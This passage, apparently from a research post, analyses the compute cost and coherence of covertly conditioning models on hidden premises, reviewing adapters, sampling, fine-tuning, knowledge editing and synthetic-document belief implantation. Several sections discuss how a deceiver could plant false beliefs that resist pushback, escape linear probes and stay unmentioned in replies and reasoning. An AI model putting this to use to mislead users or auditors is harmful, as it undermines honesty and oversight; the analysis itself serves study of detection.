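When the premise stays the same, speed hardly matters, because 631 seconds spread over a million queries is about 0.6 milliseconds per query. The lost accuracy is a bigger obstacle.

Derehag's independent test found a similar loss. With one passage, Gemma scored 0.882 reading the text and 0.755 using the adapter. With eight passages, only one of which contained the answer, it scored 0.870 reading the text but 0.198 using the eight adapters added together. Attention can skip irrelevant text, but an adapter affects every request. Several premises would therefore work better combined in one document than as separate adapters. When Derehag turned all of a user's MidBrain notes into a single adapter, accuracy was 39.1%, compared with 39.0% for the notes as text.

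Doing less arithmetic didn't always make the model faster. Handling one request at a time, Gemma with adapters ran at 0.83 times the speed of Gemma reading four documents as text, despite doing much less arithmetic. With 16 requests at once, the ratio was 1.09. Derehag suggests that the separate adapter operations take extra time when the hardware is waiting on memory.

A premise also has to outweigh what the model has already learned. Cheng, Shi and Li (2026), in *The Override Gap*, measure this in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. The difference between two logits is the log-odds between those tokens. They argue that an adapter from Doc-to-LoRA shifts this difference by roughly the same amount for every document, so it fails to override facts the model has learned strongly. The pump premise has the same limit. If other evidence put the probability of a fault at 99.9%,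 subtracting 2.77 from the log-odds would only reduce that probability to 98.4%.

The test used 194 questions on which a document contradicted a fact, for instance by giving Birmingham as the capital of the UK. Gemma gave the document's answer 68% of the time when its original belief was weakest, and 16% when it was strongest. For the best-established facts, the overall rate was 46%. Amplifying the adapter in the most active quarter of layers raised that to 61% and slowed the model by at most 2%. Asking the model each question without the adapter first, then amplifying more strongly if it seemed confident, raised the rate to 71% but took about 60% longer.

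An invented inspection doesn't contradict anything the model learned in training, so it is more like the new facts about fictional companies and people in the same benchmark. The model answered 96.7% of questions about those facts correctly without any amplification.

A premise stored in an adapter can still be read. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) loads adapters into a model and recovers their content by questioning the model, with no document in the prompt. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) also reconstructs documents by running the adapter, and argues that this is easier than working out the text from the adapter's weights alone. An auditor could recover less from a single changed bias. With a copy of the original weights, they could see that −1.39 had become −4.16, but not that an inspection was the reason.

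### Shared or separate paths in real networks

None of these experiments traced one premise through all the answers that depend on it, so the evidence on paths is indirect. It suggests that real networks are somewhere between the two pump examples.

Different wordings of a question seem to share a path. Cheng and colleagues asked about each of 72 contradicted facts in two or three ways. With the ordinary adapter, the model gave the document's answer to every wording for 32 facts, to no wording for 26 and to only some for 14. If the wordings had succeeded or failed independently at the same average rate, only about 24 facts would have had matching results, instead of 58. (Some of this agreement must come from the fact that some beliefs are harder to override than others.)

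Answers to different questions about the same passage seem to be learned more separately. Derehag fitted an adapter to each of 160 passages using generated questions. The model became almost as accurate on the answers those questions covered as it was with the text, but it got worse on other answers. Similarly, when Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a prefix simply to predict a document's text, the model could recite the document perfectly but did badly on other kinds of question.

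Doc-to-LoRA's mistakes also suggest that the adapter can hold a passage's content without the right connections. Derehag looked at questions the model answered correctly with the text but wrongly with the adapter. In 46% of these cases, the wrong answer was the right answer to another question about the same passage, compared with 10% for the model with no document.

Consequences that depend on a second fact are harder still. Zheng and colleagues found that the model answered at most 3% of questions that combined a fact from the adapter with one it already knew, compared with at least 80% when the new fact was in the text. (Cheng and colleagues measured 68% on a small set of similar questions with Doc-to-LoRA, so the result depends heavily on the adapter and the test.)

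These models had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may share more. But the networks tested so far draw fewer of a premise's consequences when it is stored in the weights than when it is given in text. The remedy is more training, which increases K but not m. In the distillation runs by Charakorn and colleagues, each generated question added about 6.3 seconds, so 10,000 questions would take about 17.5 hours, or 63 milliseconds per query when spread over a million queries.

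## When the premise cannot be expressed as input: sampling, guidance and search

Context distillation needs a teacher that accepts the premise as input. If the pump network has no input for inspections, there is no teacher to imitate, and the system has to compute the distorted answers another way. An interface can leave out four kinds of evidence.

| What the interface leaves out | Example for the pump | Usual substitute |
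|---|---|---|
| A variable | The network has no inspection slot | Evidence on a related variable, or sampling |
| Uncertain evidence | Yesterday's inspection was probably clean | A weighted average of several forward passes |
| A condition on the network's own output or on later events | The log the network is writing will end without a leak | Sampling with look-ahead, or fine-tuning |
| A change to the prior or to a mechanism | A new sensor gives more false alarms | Reweighting, retraining, or a network that takes the model as input |

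### A missing variable

Suppose the network has slots for the fault, the alarm and the leak only. The inspection affects the other answers only through the pump's condition, and a clean result is 16 times as likely from a sound pump as from a faulty one. The system can therefore run the network three times, with the fault slot set to "yes", "no" and "unknown". The first two runs give leak risks of 50% and 2%, and the third gives a 20% chance of a fault. Weighting the sound case by 16 gives

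(1 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 16 × 0.8 × 0.02) / (1 × 0.2 + 16 × 0.8) = 0.356 / 13 = 2.7%

A network with an inspection slot would give the same answer. The extra computation m is two forward passes, and someone has to supply the ratio of 16 because the network never learned anything about inspections.

The system could also mislead the operator with no extra computation by setting the fault slot to "no" and reporting a leak risk of 2%. An interface often accepts a premise similar to the one it excludes.

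### Uncertain evidence

A slot that takes only "yes", "no" or "unknown" cannot represent "probably". A deceiver might prefer "probably", because a direct question about the inspection would then get a less extreme answer. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (Munk, Mead and Wood, 2022) compares the main ways to update on uncertain evidence, including Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's virtual evidence.

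Jeffrey's rule takes the stated uncertainty as the final probability. If the premise is that the inspection was clean with probability 90%, the leak risk is the average of the two hard-evidence answers:

0.9 × 2.7% + 0.1 × 28.1% = 5.3%

(The 99.9% premise that avoided a division by zero earlier was an application of this rule.)

Virtual evidence takes the uncertainty as a strength of evidence. Suppose an unnamed source is nine times as likely to report a clean inspection if there was one. The original 65% chance of a clean inspection still counts, so the leak risk is

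(9 × 0.65 × 2.7% + 1 × 0.35 × 28.1%) / (9 × 0.65 + 1 × 0.35) = 4.2%

and the chance of a clean inspection rises to 94.4%, not 90%.

Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence are easy to confuse. Munk and colleagues give the example of a falling ball, timed at 0.5 seconds give or take 0.05. The stated uncertainty could describe a distribution over the true time, which requires Jeffrey's rule, or an error in the reading, which requires virtual evidence.

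The choice also affects a deceiver's coherence. The table compares a system that resets the inspection to 90% for each question with one that always adds the same 9-to-1 evidence.

| Question | Reset to 90% each time | Fixed 9-to-1 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Will the alarm sound? | 15.5% | 13.6% |
| The alarm sounded: will there be a leak? | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| The alarm stayed quiet: will there be a leak? | 2.6% | 2.3% |
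| Will there be a leak? (asked directly) | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Will there be a leak? (average of the two alarm cases) | 4.0% | 4.2% |

The first system fails the averaging check because an alarm makes a clean inspection less likely, and resetting the inspection to 90% discards that information. The second system passes because the 9-to-1 report is a fixed piece of evidence.

The first system could avoid the contradiction by applying Jeffrey's rule once, before any question arrives, and then conditioning in the usual way. The Jeffrey update is equivalent to virtual evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4.85 to 1, which raises the probability from 65% to 90%.

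*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) describes Jeffrey's rule as correcting a belief and Pearl's as improving it, and notes that the order of repeated Jeffrey updates can matter. Setting the inspection to 90% clean and then the alarm to 80% likely gives a leak risk of 17.3%, while the reverse order gives 9.3%. According to *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024), when there are several pieces of evidence, the two rules differ in whether they assume the pieces are independent.

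Jeffrey's rule takes two forward passes here instead of one. Virtual evidence takes a third pass to find the probability of a clean inspection given the rest of the query. The number of passes can double with each additional uncertain variable, so ten uncertain variables could require 1,024 passes. Networks that accept soft evidence directly, such as the Amortized Conditioning Engine, avoid these extra passes for the variables they cover.

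### Discarding samples that don't fit

Rejection sampling works for any premise that someone can check on a finished sample. The system draws a sample without conditioning on the premise, keeps it if the premise is true in it, and otherwise tries again. Each kept sample takes 1 / P(E) draws on average, where P(E) is the probability that the premise is true in a draw.

After an alarm, a clean inspection has a probability of 28%, so the system must draw about 3.6 samples on average to keep one. For a one-in-a-million premise, it must draw a million on average, and even after three million draws there is a 5% chance that it has kept none. A useful estimate also needs many kept samples. Estimating the 7.9% leak risk with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 730 kept samples, or 2,600 draws, whereas a network with an input for the inspection result needs one forward pass.

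The earlier limit on a misleading premise's probability also sets a minimum number of draws. If a premise raises the probability of X from P(X) to P(X | E), each kept sample takes at least P(X | E) / P(X) draws on average. Raising a probability from 1% to 90% therefore takes at least 90 draws. Raising the chance of no leak from 64.8% to 92.1% could take as few as 1.4, so even this crude method can condition on a reassuring premise with little computation.

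If the system draws fresh samples for every question, its answers will also contradict each other slightly, because the random errors differ between questions. It can avoid this by storing one pool of kept samples and counting within it to answer every question. Frequencies in a fixed set of samples obey the laws of probability exactly, so the answers are coherent however small the pool is.

With a pool, the sampling also has to be done only once. Storing 10,000 pump samples with a clean inspection takes about 15,400 draws, and later questions can be answered just by counting. For a one-in-a-million premise, a pool of the same size takes ten billion draws, which is still 10,000 per question when spread over a million questions. The method breaks down when a question's own evidence is so rare that hardly any stored samples match it, or when the questions are open-ended text.

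### Weighting samples instead of discarding them

Importance sampling draws from one distribution, μ, and weights each sample by how much more probable it is under the distribution the system wants, ν. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in a fairly general setting the number of samples this takes is roughly

n ≈ exp(D(ν ‖ μ))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(ν/μ) over samples from ν. About that many samples are both necessary and sufficient.

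If the sampler ignores the premise, every sample in which the premise is true should be 1 / P(E) times as probable as it is. The divergence is then log(1 / P(E)), and the formula gives 1 / P(E) again. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) sharpened the result by finding an exact condition for the estimate of a rare event's probability to become accurate. The number of samples must be much larger than the weight of a typical draw from the conditioned distribution. For plain sampling that weight is exactly 1 / P(E), so the system needs many more than 1 / P(E) draws.

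Weighting can still greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a network generates the condition of 100 separate pumps, each faulty with probability 20%, and the premise is that all 100 passed an inspection. If the system also simulates the inspections and rejects any sample in which a pump fails, it keeps about one sample in 5 × 10¹⁸. It could instead sample only the faults and weight the samples so that each pump's fault probability becomes the correct 1.5%. The divergence is 0.165 per pump, or 16.5 in total, so it needs about e^16.5, or 15 million, samples, give or take a factor of 30.

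The same formula gives about five samples for ten pumps and more than 10⁷¹ for a thousand. (A system could of course treat unconnected pumps one at a time. It can't do that with the words of a document, where each depends on those before it.)

Using too few samples makes the estimate noisy. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that it also usually makes the total weight far too low, because the rare samples that should carry most of the weight are missing. They warn that the variance measured in the samples doesn't reliably show whether there are enough.

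### Looking ahead while writing

A language model has difficulty with conditions on text it has not yet written. Suppose a model writes a log in 100 steps and has a 90% chance at each step of staying within the premise. Only about one complete log in 38,000 will satisfy the premise. Checking each step and redoing any that breaks the premise takes only about 111 single-step draws per log.

Step-by-step checking gives the wrong probabilities, though, if an early choice affects the chances later on. Take a two-line log, in which the first line is "alarm" or "quiet", the second is "leak" or "no leak", and the premise is that it ends with "no leak". Redoing only the second line leaves the chance of "alarm" at 26%. The correct method multiplies each opening by the chance that it leads to the required ending:

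- alarm: 0.26 × 0.648 = 0.168
- quiet: 0.74 × 0.967 = 0.716

The chance of "alarm" should therefore be 0.168 / 0.884, or 19%.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues call this multiplier a twist function in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024). Computing it exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, so they train a network to estimate it.

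1. It keeps a set of partial texts, for example 50.
2. It extends each by one token, favouring tokens from which the estimated chance of satisfying the premise is high.
3. It copies the promising texts and drops the others.
4. At the end, it weights the finished texts by the real condition instead of the estimate.

Because of the last step, poor estimates don't change the method's target distribution and only increase the number of texts it needs. With perfect estimates, one text would be enough, and m would be little more than the computation needed to run the estimator. With 50 texts, generation takes at least 50 times as much computation as writing one.

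The estimator only has to be trained once, but a rare premise means that training also takes a lot of computation, because it uses texts that satisfy the premise. Zhao and colleagues suggest collecting these texts by rejection sampling when the model produces them in reasonable time. For a one-in-a-million premise, collecting 1,000 examples would mean generating about a billion complete texts. When that is too slow, they use approximate examples from the sampler itself.

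They also describe a way to prepare for many premises at once. If the system can simulate the later observation, it can write a text and then sample an observation given that text. Each pair is an exact training example for the observation sampled, so no sample is wasted. However, rare observations hardly appear in this training.

Later methods divide the work differently. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) estimates the look-ahead while the model writes, which removes the training but adds computation to every query. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) lets a person design the function by hand, for example by favouring partial sentences that contain words typical of the target grammatical construction.

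### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model can condition on known variables by holding them fixed at every sampling step, but this works only for conditions the model learned to accept. For other conditions, such as a separate classifier assigning a particular label to the finished sample, the system can guide each step towards samples that will probably meet the condition.

Applying the condition only at the end wastes most of the computation. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the final weights then vary widely and that the surviving samples descend from only a few of the original ones. The ideal guide again looks ahead. For diffusion models that gradually fill in hidden tokens, *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) defines it as the expected final weight over the remaining steps.

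According to *BridgeTwist* (2026), calculating that expectation exactly is intractable, so existing samplers estimate the finished sample from the current noisy one and test the condition on that estimate. This can misdirect sampling when the noisy sample could still become either of two very different results, because the estimate may be an average that resembles neither.

Guidance of this kind needs no training on the premise, and the computation it adds at run time depends on the method. Backpropagating through the network at every step roughly doubles the computation, and carrying several candidate samples multiplies the total by their number. Unlike rejection sampling, guidance always produces a sample, but without a final correction that sample comes from a distribution that only approximates the conditional one.

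### Fine-tuning a language model to fit an ending

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, move the whole calculation into training. They use a generative flow network (GFlowNet) objective, which trains a model to produce each output with probability proportional to a score. Suppose a story has a beginning X and an ending Y, and the model has to write the middle, Z. Sampling a suitable middle is hard, but any language model can easily compute the probability of a complete story XZY. Hu and colleagues use that probability as the score. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to write each middle with the probability that the original model implies for it, given the beginning and the ending.

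The experiment used five-sentence stories with the fourth sentence missing, 900 for training and 100 for testing. The table gives BERTScore, which measures how close the new sentence is to the real one in meaning, and a rating by GPT-4.

| Method | BERTScore | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to fill the gap | 0.081 | 2.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.094 | 2.7 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 0.184 | 3.4 |

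The model in the first row had the ending in its prompt but used it poorly. After GFlowNet fine-tuning, it generates a new middle one token at a time, as usual, so it needs no search at run time.

A second experiment conditioned on reaching the right answer. A 6-billion-parameter model solved addition and subtraction problems step by step, with a calculator that handled two numbers at a time. Training used 50 worked solutions and 1,000 problems with answers only, and favoured steps that led to the right answer.

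| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (none in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

The fine-tuned model did best at every length, but its accuracy fell by more than half as the length increased from three numbers to five. A premise trained this way could likewise have less effect on queries that differ from the training queries.

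The run-time saving appeared in a third test, where the model had to find likely continuations of a prompt. With a fifth as many attempts, the model performed about as well as diverse beam search, a standard search method.

This fine-tuning takes its target from the original model's probabilities, so unlike training on false statements, it doesn't require anyone to write texts that assert the premise. It also doesn't need existing samples that satisfy the condition. But it does have to find high-scoring outputs during training, and Hu and colleagues describe that exploration as an open problem for more complex cases.

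### Networks that take the model as input

Some premises change how evidence should be interpreted. Suppose a system silently assumes that a new sensor gives false alarms 60% of the time instead of 10%. An alarm is then weak evidence of a leak, and the leak risk after one drops from 35.2% to 15.1%. No setting of the alarm, leak or inspection slots can express this assumption.

The system could reweight samples, counting each alarm from a sound pump six times. It could also retrain the network on data from the altered sensor. The run-time priors of the Amortized Conditioning Engine don't help, because they change the prior distribution of a latent variable, not how the alarm responds to that variable.

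*Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) removes the need to retrain for a family of such changes. Its network, AFIN, takes a description of the statistical model as input along with the data. The description lists one factor for the prior and one for each observation. Each factor has a type, such as "Gaussian prior", and numbers, such as a mean or a noise level.

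AFIN converts each factor into a set of learned features and lets the factors exchange information through attention. It then adds the features and converts the sum into a Gaussian approximation of the posterior. The exchange matters because the effect of one observation depends on the others. A smaller version without this exchange had more than five times the error in its estimated means.

To train the network, Ko and Domke repeatedly drew a random model, latent values and matching data, and adjusted the network to give the true latent values a high probability. The models had up to 16 latent variables and 256 observations, and covered three types of prior and four types of likelihood (the rule that relates an observation to the latent variables). Training took less than 24 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

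Within that family, a false noise level or prior only changes numbers in the description, so the network processes the same number of factors and m is zero. An invented observation adds a factor, which increases the attention work by about 3% when there are 64 genuine observations.

AFIN's answers were good but not exact. On 144 synthetic problems, one forward pass took about 15 milliseconds, and its errors were of the same order as those of variational fits that took much longer. Given enough time, MCMC was more accurate on the problems with little data. The speed comparison somewhat favors AFIN, which ran on a graphics processor while the other two methods ran on a single processor core. AFIN's 90% intervals contained the true value 87.5% of the time.

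Ko and Domke also tried 12 real datasets, half of them larger than any in training. They used AFIN's forward pass as the starting point for importance sampling. With 500 million samples, which took 2 to 10 seconds per dataset, the result was closer to a long MCMC reference run than that of any competing method at its largest budget. The sampling uses the same description as the forward pass, so if the description included a false sensor, sampling would make the false answer more precise.

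Adding an unfamiliar type of evidence still takes a little training. Ko and Domke added a likelihood for counts, such as the number of leaks in a month.

| What they trained | Error in the means | Error after importance sampling | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small adapter for the new type | 0.117 | 0.032 | 5.0 |
| The adapter and the whole network | 0.079 | 0.033 | 8.4 |

Five GPU-hours works out to about 18 milliseconds per query over a million queries, roughly the time of one more forward pass, but half an hour per query over ten. The adapter also doesn't change the network's answers for any other type of evidence.

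A problem's size limits AFIN more firmly than its type does. On problems with up to 400 observations, AFIN's 90% intervals contained the true value 91% of the time, but with up to 1,024 observations that fell to 57%. Its direct answers also got worse when problems had more latent variables than in training, and importance sampling only partly corrected them. Computation grows with the square of both the number of observations and the number of latent variables.

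The family excludes many premises. AFIN's latent variables are continuous, so the pump's yes-or-no fault would have to become something like a degree of wear. Observations must also be independent once the latent variables are known, which rules out a premise such as "each alarm makes the sensor more likely to go off again". Wu and Goodman's earlier network accepts a wider range of premises because it reads the text of a probabilistic program and can take any change that can be written as code. But Ko and Domke note that it matches MCMC only after further fitting to the particular task, so each new premise would need its own one-time fitting.

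## Training the premise into the weights: what it costs and how far it spreads

Context distillation adds a premise to a network's weights by training the network to match a teacher that has the premise in its context. A premise can also be added without a teacher, either by fine-tuning on text that asserts it or by editing selected weights directly.

### Fine-tuning and direct editing

Fine-tuning continues a network's training on new text, and each update adjusts the weights to make that text more probable. The simplest version uses one sentence and a few paraphrases. Synthetic-document fine-tuning uses thousands of documents written as if the premise were true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in four steps in *Believe It or Not*.

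1. Write a "universe context", several paragraphs that describe a world in which the premise is true.
2. Have a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers.
3. Put a tag at the start of each document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without this step, the trained model brought up the premise in answers to unrelated questions.
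4. Train an adapter on the mixture.

Direct editing treats some of a network's layers as lookup tables. A vector k that represents a subject, such as the pump, goes into a layer with weight matrix W, and a vector Wk that carries facts about the subject comes out. The smallest change that makes the layer return a new vector v for that subject is

ΔW = (v − Wk)kᵀ / |k|²

This has the same form as the earlier formula for replacing a context with a change in weights. Practical methods refine it; AlphaEdit, for example, allows only changes that hardly affect the layer's output on a large sample of other text.

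### What conditioning would change

Suppose someone trains a pump network to answer that yesterday's inspection was clean, raising the probability it gives for a clean inspection from 65% to nearly 100%. Conditioning on a clean inspection would also lower the leak risk from 11.6% to 2.7% and the chance of an alarm from 26% to 11.2%, but neither training method includes a step that computes those changes. Fine-tuning on the sentence rewards the network only for making that sentence more probable, so the other answers change only as far as they happen to depend on the same weights. If the leak risk stayed at 11.6%, the network's answers would be inconsistent, because it would put the probability of a clean inspection at nearly 100% and the leak risk after a clean inspection at 2.7%.

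Synthetic documents can fill this gap by also stating the premise's consequences. Their writer then decides what follows from the premise, so training on them is closer to conditioning on a whole story than on one sentence.

A one-sentence premise sometimes leaves its consequences open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the year might have a different length, or something else might keep it the same, and the universe context has to specify which. Exact conditioning would instead spread probability over the possibilities. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, Canadian or from a third country, and it isn't obvious what an edited model should answer.

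### An edited network compared with exact posteriors

Hase and colleagues avoided this difficulty by building a world in which the right answer is always known. It has 100,000 facts about named people and things, drawn from the database Wikidata. Some facts make others more likely, as when where a person studied affects their probable occupation. They generated 204 million tokens of sentences about this world and trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on them until it could recall more than 90% of the facts.

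A Bayesian model fitted to the same sentences treats a new fact as extra observations, either 1,000 of them or just enough to raise the fact's probability to 95%, and gives the exact posterior for every related statement.

The test set had 5,000 edits, each of which changed one fact by training a very small adapter. The table covers the edits that should also have changed the most likely answer to a related question about the same subject.

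| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact: agreement with the Bayesian model | 90% | 100% |
| Related fact about the same subject: agreement | 97% | 1% |
| Related fact: average error in probability | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Same kind of fact about another subject: agreement | 91% | 90% |

After learning that a person had studied somewhere else, the network almost always gave the same occupation as before. Its agreement with the correct answer fell from 97% to 1%, mainly because the correct answer had changed and the network's hadn't. In one example, the edit should have changed a person's probable occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the network didn't make that inference. It didn't even apply the new fact to the same sentence with "is true" added at the end.

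This is the closest available test of whether training amounts to conditioning, and the network failed it almost completely. But the network was tiny by current standards, and Hase and colleagues say a larger one might do better. Tests on larger models score answers as right or wrong, so they can show that a consequence changed, but not whether its probability moved by the right amount.

### Six kinds of ripple effect

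Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built the best-known of these tests, RippleEdits, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. It contains about 5,000 edits and checks six things after an edit is made. One edit gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Correct result after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Nicholas has Prince as a sibling |
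| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's profession |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Nicholas |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson, the same man, also has the new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

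The last two criteria test whether an edit spreads too far, and the others test whether it spreads far enough. Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five language models. The methods were good at changing the edited fact but did poorly on most of the criteria. Larger models did better, and edits to facts about frequently mentioned people and places caused more logical errors.

The best scores came from putting the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights, but even those left plenty of room for improvement.

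Edited models do worst on the two compositionality criteria, according to *RIPPLECOT* (2024). In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) found that more recent fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters still answered only 26% to 30% of the Compositionality I questions correctly.

### Plausible premises take hold

The premises in these benchmarks are often bizarre, whereas a deceiver could pick a believable one. Slocum and colleagues tested how much this matters by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The facts were of four kinds:

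- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- believable but false events from before then, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- blatant errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

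They compared training on synthetic documents with AlphaEdit and with the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts. One false fact was that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see how far it spread, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

Both the documents and the prompts made the model use the false facts in tasks like these, though they often failed when the facts were blatantly false. AlphaEdit tended to install one aspect of a fact without the rest.

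When a second model argued against the false fact over four turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the document-trained model usually defended it. Telling the document-trained model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false made little difference. In a separate test on a reasoning model, up to 1,200 tokens of written reasoning didn't consistently weaken the false facts either.

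Blatant errors were much less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but labeled it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it, so its answers didn't consistently follow the false law.

Premises such as a clean inspection yesterday or a clinician who reads every conversation belong with the events set after the training data ends. Premises of this kind were also the hardest to detect inside a network. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. The probe flagged most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of the events set after the training data ends and three of the five set before.

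### Stories, isolated facts and written reasoning

In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on plausibility with a different method. They had the model write questions that could be answered only by combining the new fact with older ones. They then used context distillation on these questions, with a background story given only to the teacher.

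The table shows results for Qwen3-32B on realistic updates, such as a company appointing a fictional chief executive. The model learned all the updates in the dataset together.

| Method | New fact, reworded question | The same after written reasoning | Question that depends on the new fact | Neighbouring facts still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (direct editing) | 37.7% | 6.2% | 3.0% | 76.3% |
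| AlphaEdit (direct editing) | 63.2% | 13.5% | 4.3% | 85.9% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 100% | 97.7% | 86.5% | 88.4% |
| Stories and multi-step questions | 99.4% | 97.1% | 93.8% | 90.4% |

Direct edits depended heavily on the wording of the question. With the original wording and no written reasoning, AlphaEdit's success rate was 96.5%, but it fell to 17.5% when the model reasoned first. A deceiver who relied on such an edit would have to keep the network from writing out its reasoning.

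Ordinary fine-tuning looks good in this table, but it did much worse on a second dataset of deliberately false facts, such as Japan's official language being Swedish. The model still recalled every edited fact, but it answered only 23.7% of the questions that depended on one. (Those questions can require up to four edited facts, so plausibility isn't the only difference between the datasets.)

The stories raised the figure there to 89.0%, but with written reasoning it dropped to 43.6%. In one case the model recalled the false fact, labelled it "fictional" in its reasoning and went back to the old answer. Training on the teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers raised the figure to 83.0%.

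Replacing the stories with bare statements made the results worse. The teacher's reasoning then included remarks about having to go along with a fact the user had supplied, and the student learned to treat that fact as a temporary assumption. A premise is therefore easier to train into the student when it comes with a believable background.

### Damage to unrelated knowledge

Training can also change answers that have nothing to do with the premise. Shi edited one fact at a time and then repeated questions the model had previously answered correctly. Some were about the same kind of fact for another subject, such as a different person's citizenship, and others were unrelated. Fine-tuning consisted of 40 passes over the new fact and six paraphrases of it. The table gives the share of answers that were still correct.

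| Model | Same kind of fact, fine-tuning | Unrelated facts, fine-tuning | Same kind of fact, AlphaEdit | Unrelated facts, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 83% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26% | 65% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 75% | 93% | 92% |

These losses are large for a single new fact. They would make a distortion easier to notice, and they make it less coherent because the new errors don't follow from the premise.

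An auditor might not see the damage on a standard exam. Gao and colleagues found no loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, even though their own method reduced accuracy on facts neighbouring the false ones from 96.5% to 83.3%. A more sensitive check would compare the network with an earlier copy on facts of the same kind as a suspected premise.

Training on synthetic documents can also make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether various things were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at this, though their scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed.

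### One training run for many premises

Sutradhar and Roger wanted to avoid a separate training run for each false fact. They put a fact in a tag at the start of the input, followed it with a document in which the fact is true, and trained the model to predict the document. After doing this for many facts, they put a new one in the tag and used the model as an ordinary chatbot. This is amortization again, because the model learns how to treat a premise as true instead of learning one premise.

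The main run used about 527,000 training examples covering 1,025 facts. Training on a single fact took 10,000 documents, so the main run uses less data than training each fact separately when there are more than about 53 facts. The main run also kept most of the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones.

On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B treated a new false fact as its own knowledge 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When users pushed back, the trained model did worse than one trained on the particular fact.

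The tagged premise still takes up space in every input (45 tokens in one of their examples), so this training doesn't remove the extra computation per input. Its benefit is that the model's replies don't mention the premise. In one of their tests, the untrained model went along with a tagged falsehood in 30% of answers, and nearly three quarters of those answers mentioned where the information had come from. Without the training, a premise that software slips into the input may therefore show up in the reply.

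Sutradhar and Roger reduced such mentions further with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without naming the tag anywhere, including in its written reasoning. They warn that this could teach the model to stop mentioning the tag without changing how far it accepts the fact. That is a problem for their measurements, but it would suit a deceiver, who only needs the model to use the fact in its answers and not mention the tag.

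### After how many queries is training cheaper?

Training a premise into the weights takes K units of compute once, while carrying it as tokens takes m units on every query. Training uses less total compute after K / m queries.

Shi reports that one edit takes about 11 seconds on a single GPU with 85 GB of memory, with eight edits trained together. (The method adds a term to the usual fine-tuning loss.) The comparison here is with software that adds a 20-token premise to each 200-token query, under these assumptions:

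- The model has 7 billion parameters, so reading a token takes about 14 billion operations.
- The GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations per second while answering queries, which is plausible for a recent data-centre chip that is kept busy.
- Someone merges the edit into the original weights, so that it adds nothing at run time.
- Both methods produce equally good answers.

Reading the premise again for each query takes 20 × 14 billion = 0.28 trillion operations, or 0.7 milliseconds. If the system reads the premise once and stores the results, each query needs about 2 billion extra operations, or 0.005 milliseconds.

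Shi's wording leaves it unclear whether the 11 seconds are for each edit or for all eight, so the table gives both.

| How the premise reaches the network | Extra time per query | Break-even at 11 seconds per edit | Break-even at 1.4 seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read afresh each time | 0.7 ms | 16,000 queries | 2,000 queries |
| Stored and reused | 0.005 ms | 2.2 million queries | 275,000 queries |

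A service that handles a million queries a day would pass 16,000 in about 23 minutes and 2.2 million in a little over two days. If the GPU processed queries at half the assumed speed, the extra time per query would double and every break-even point would halve.

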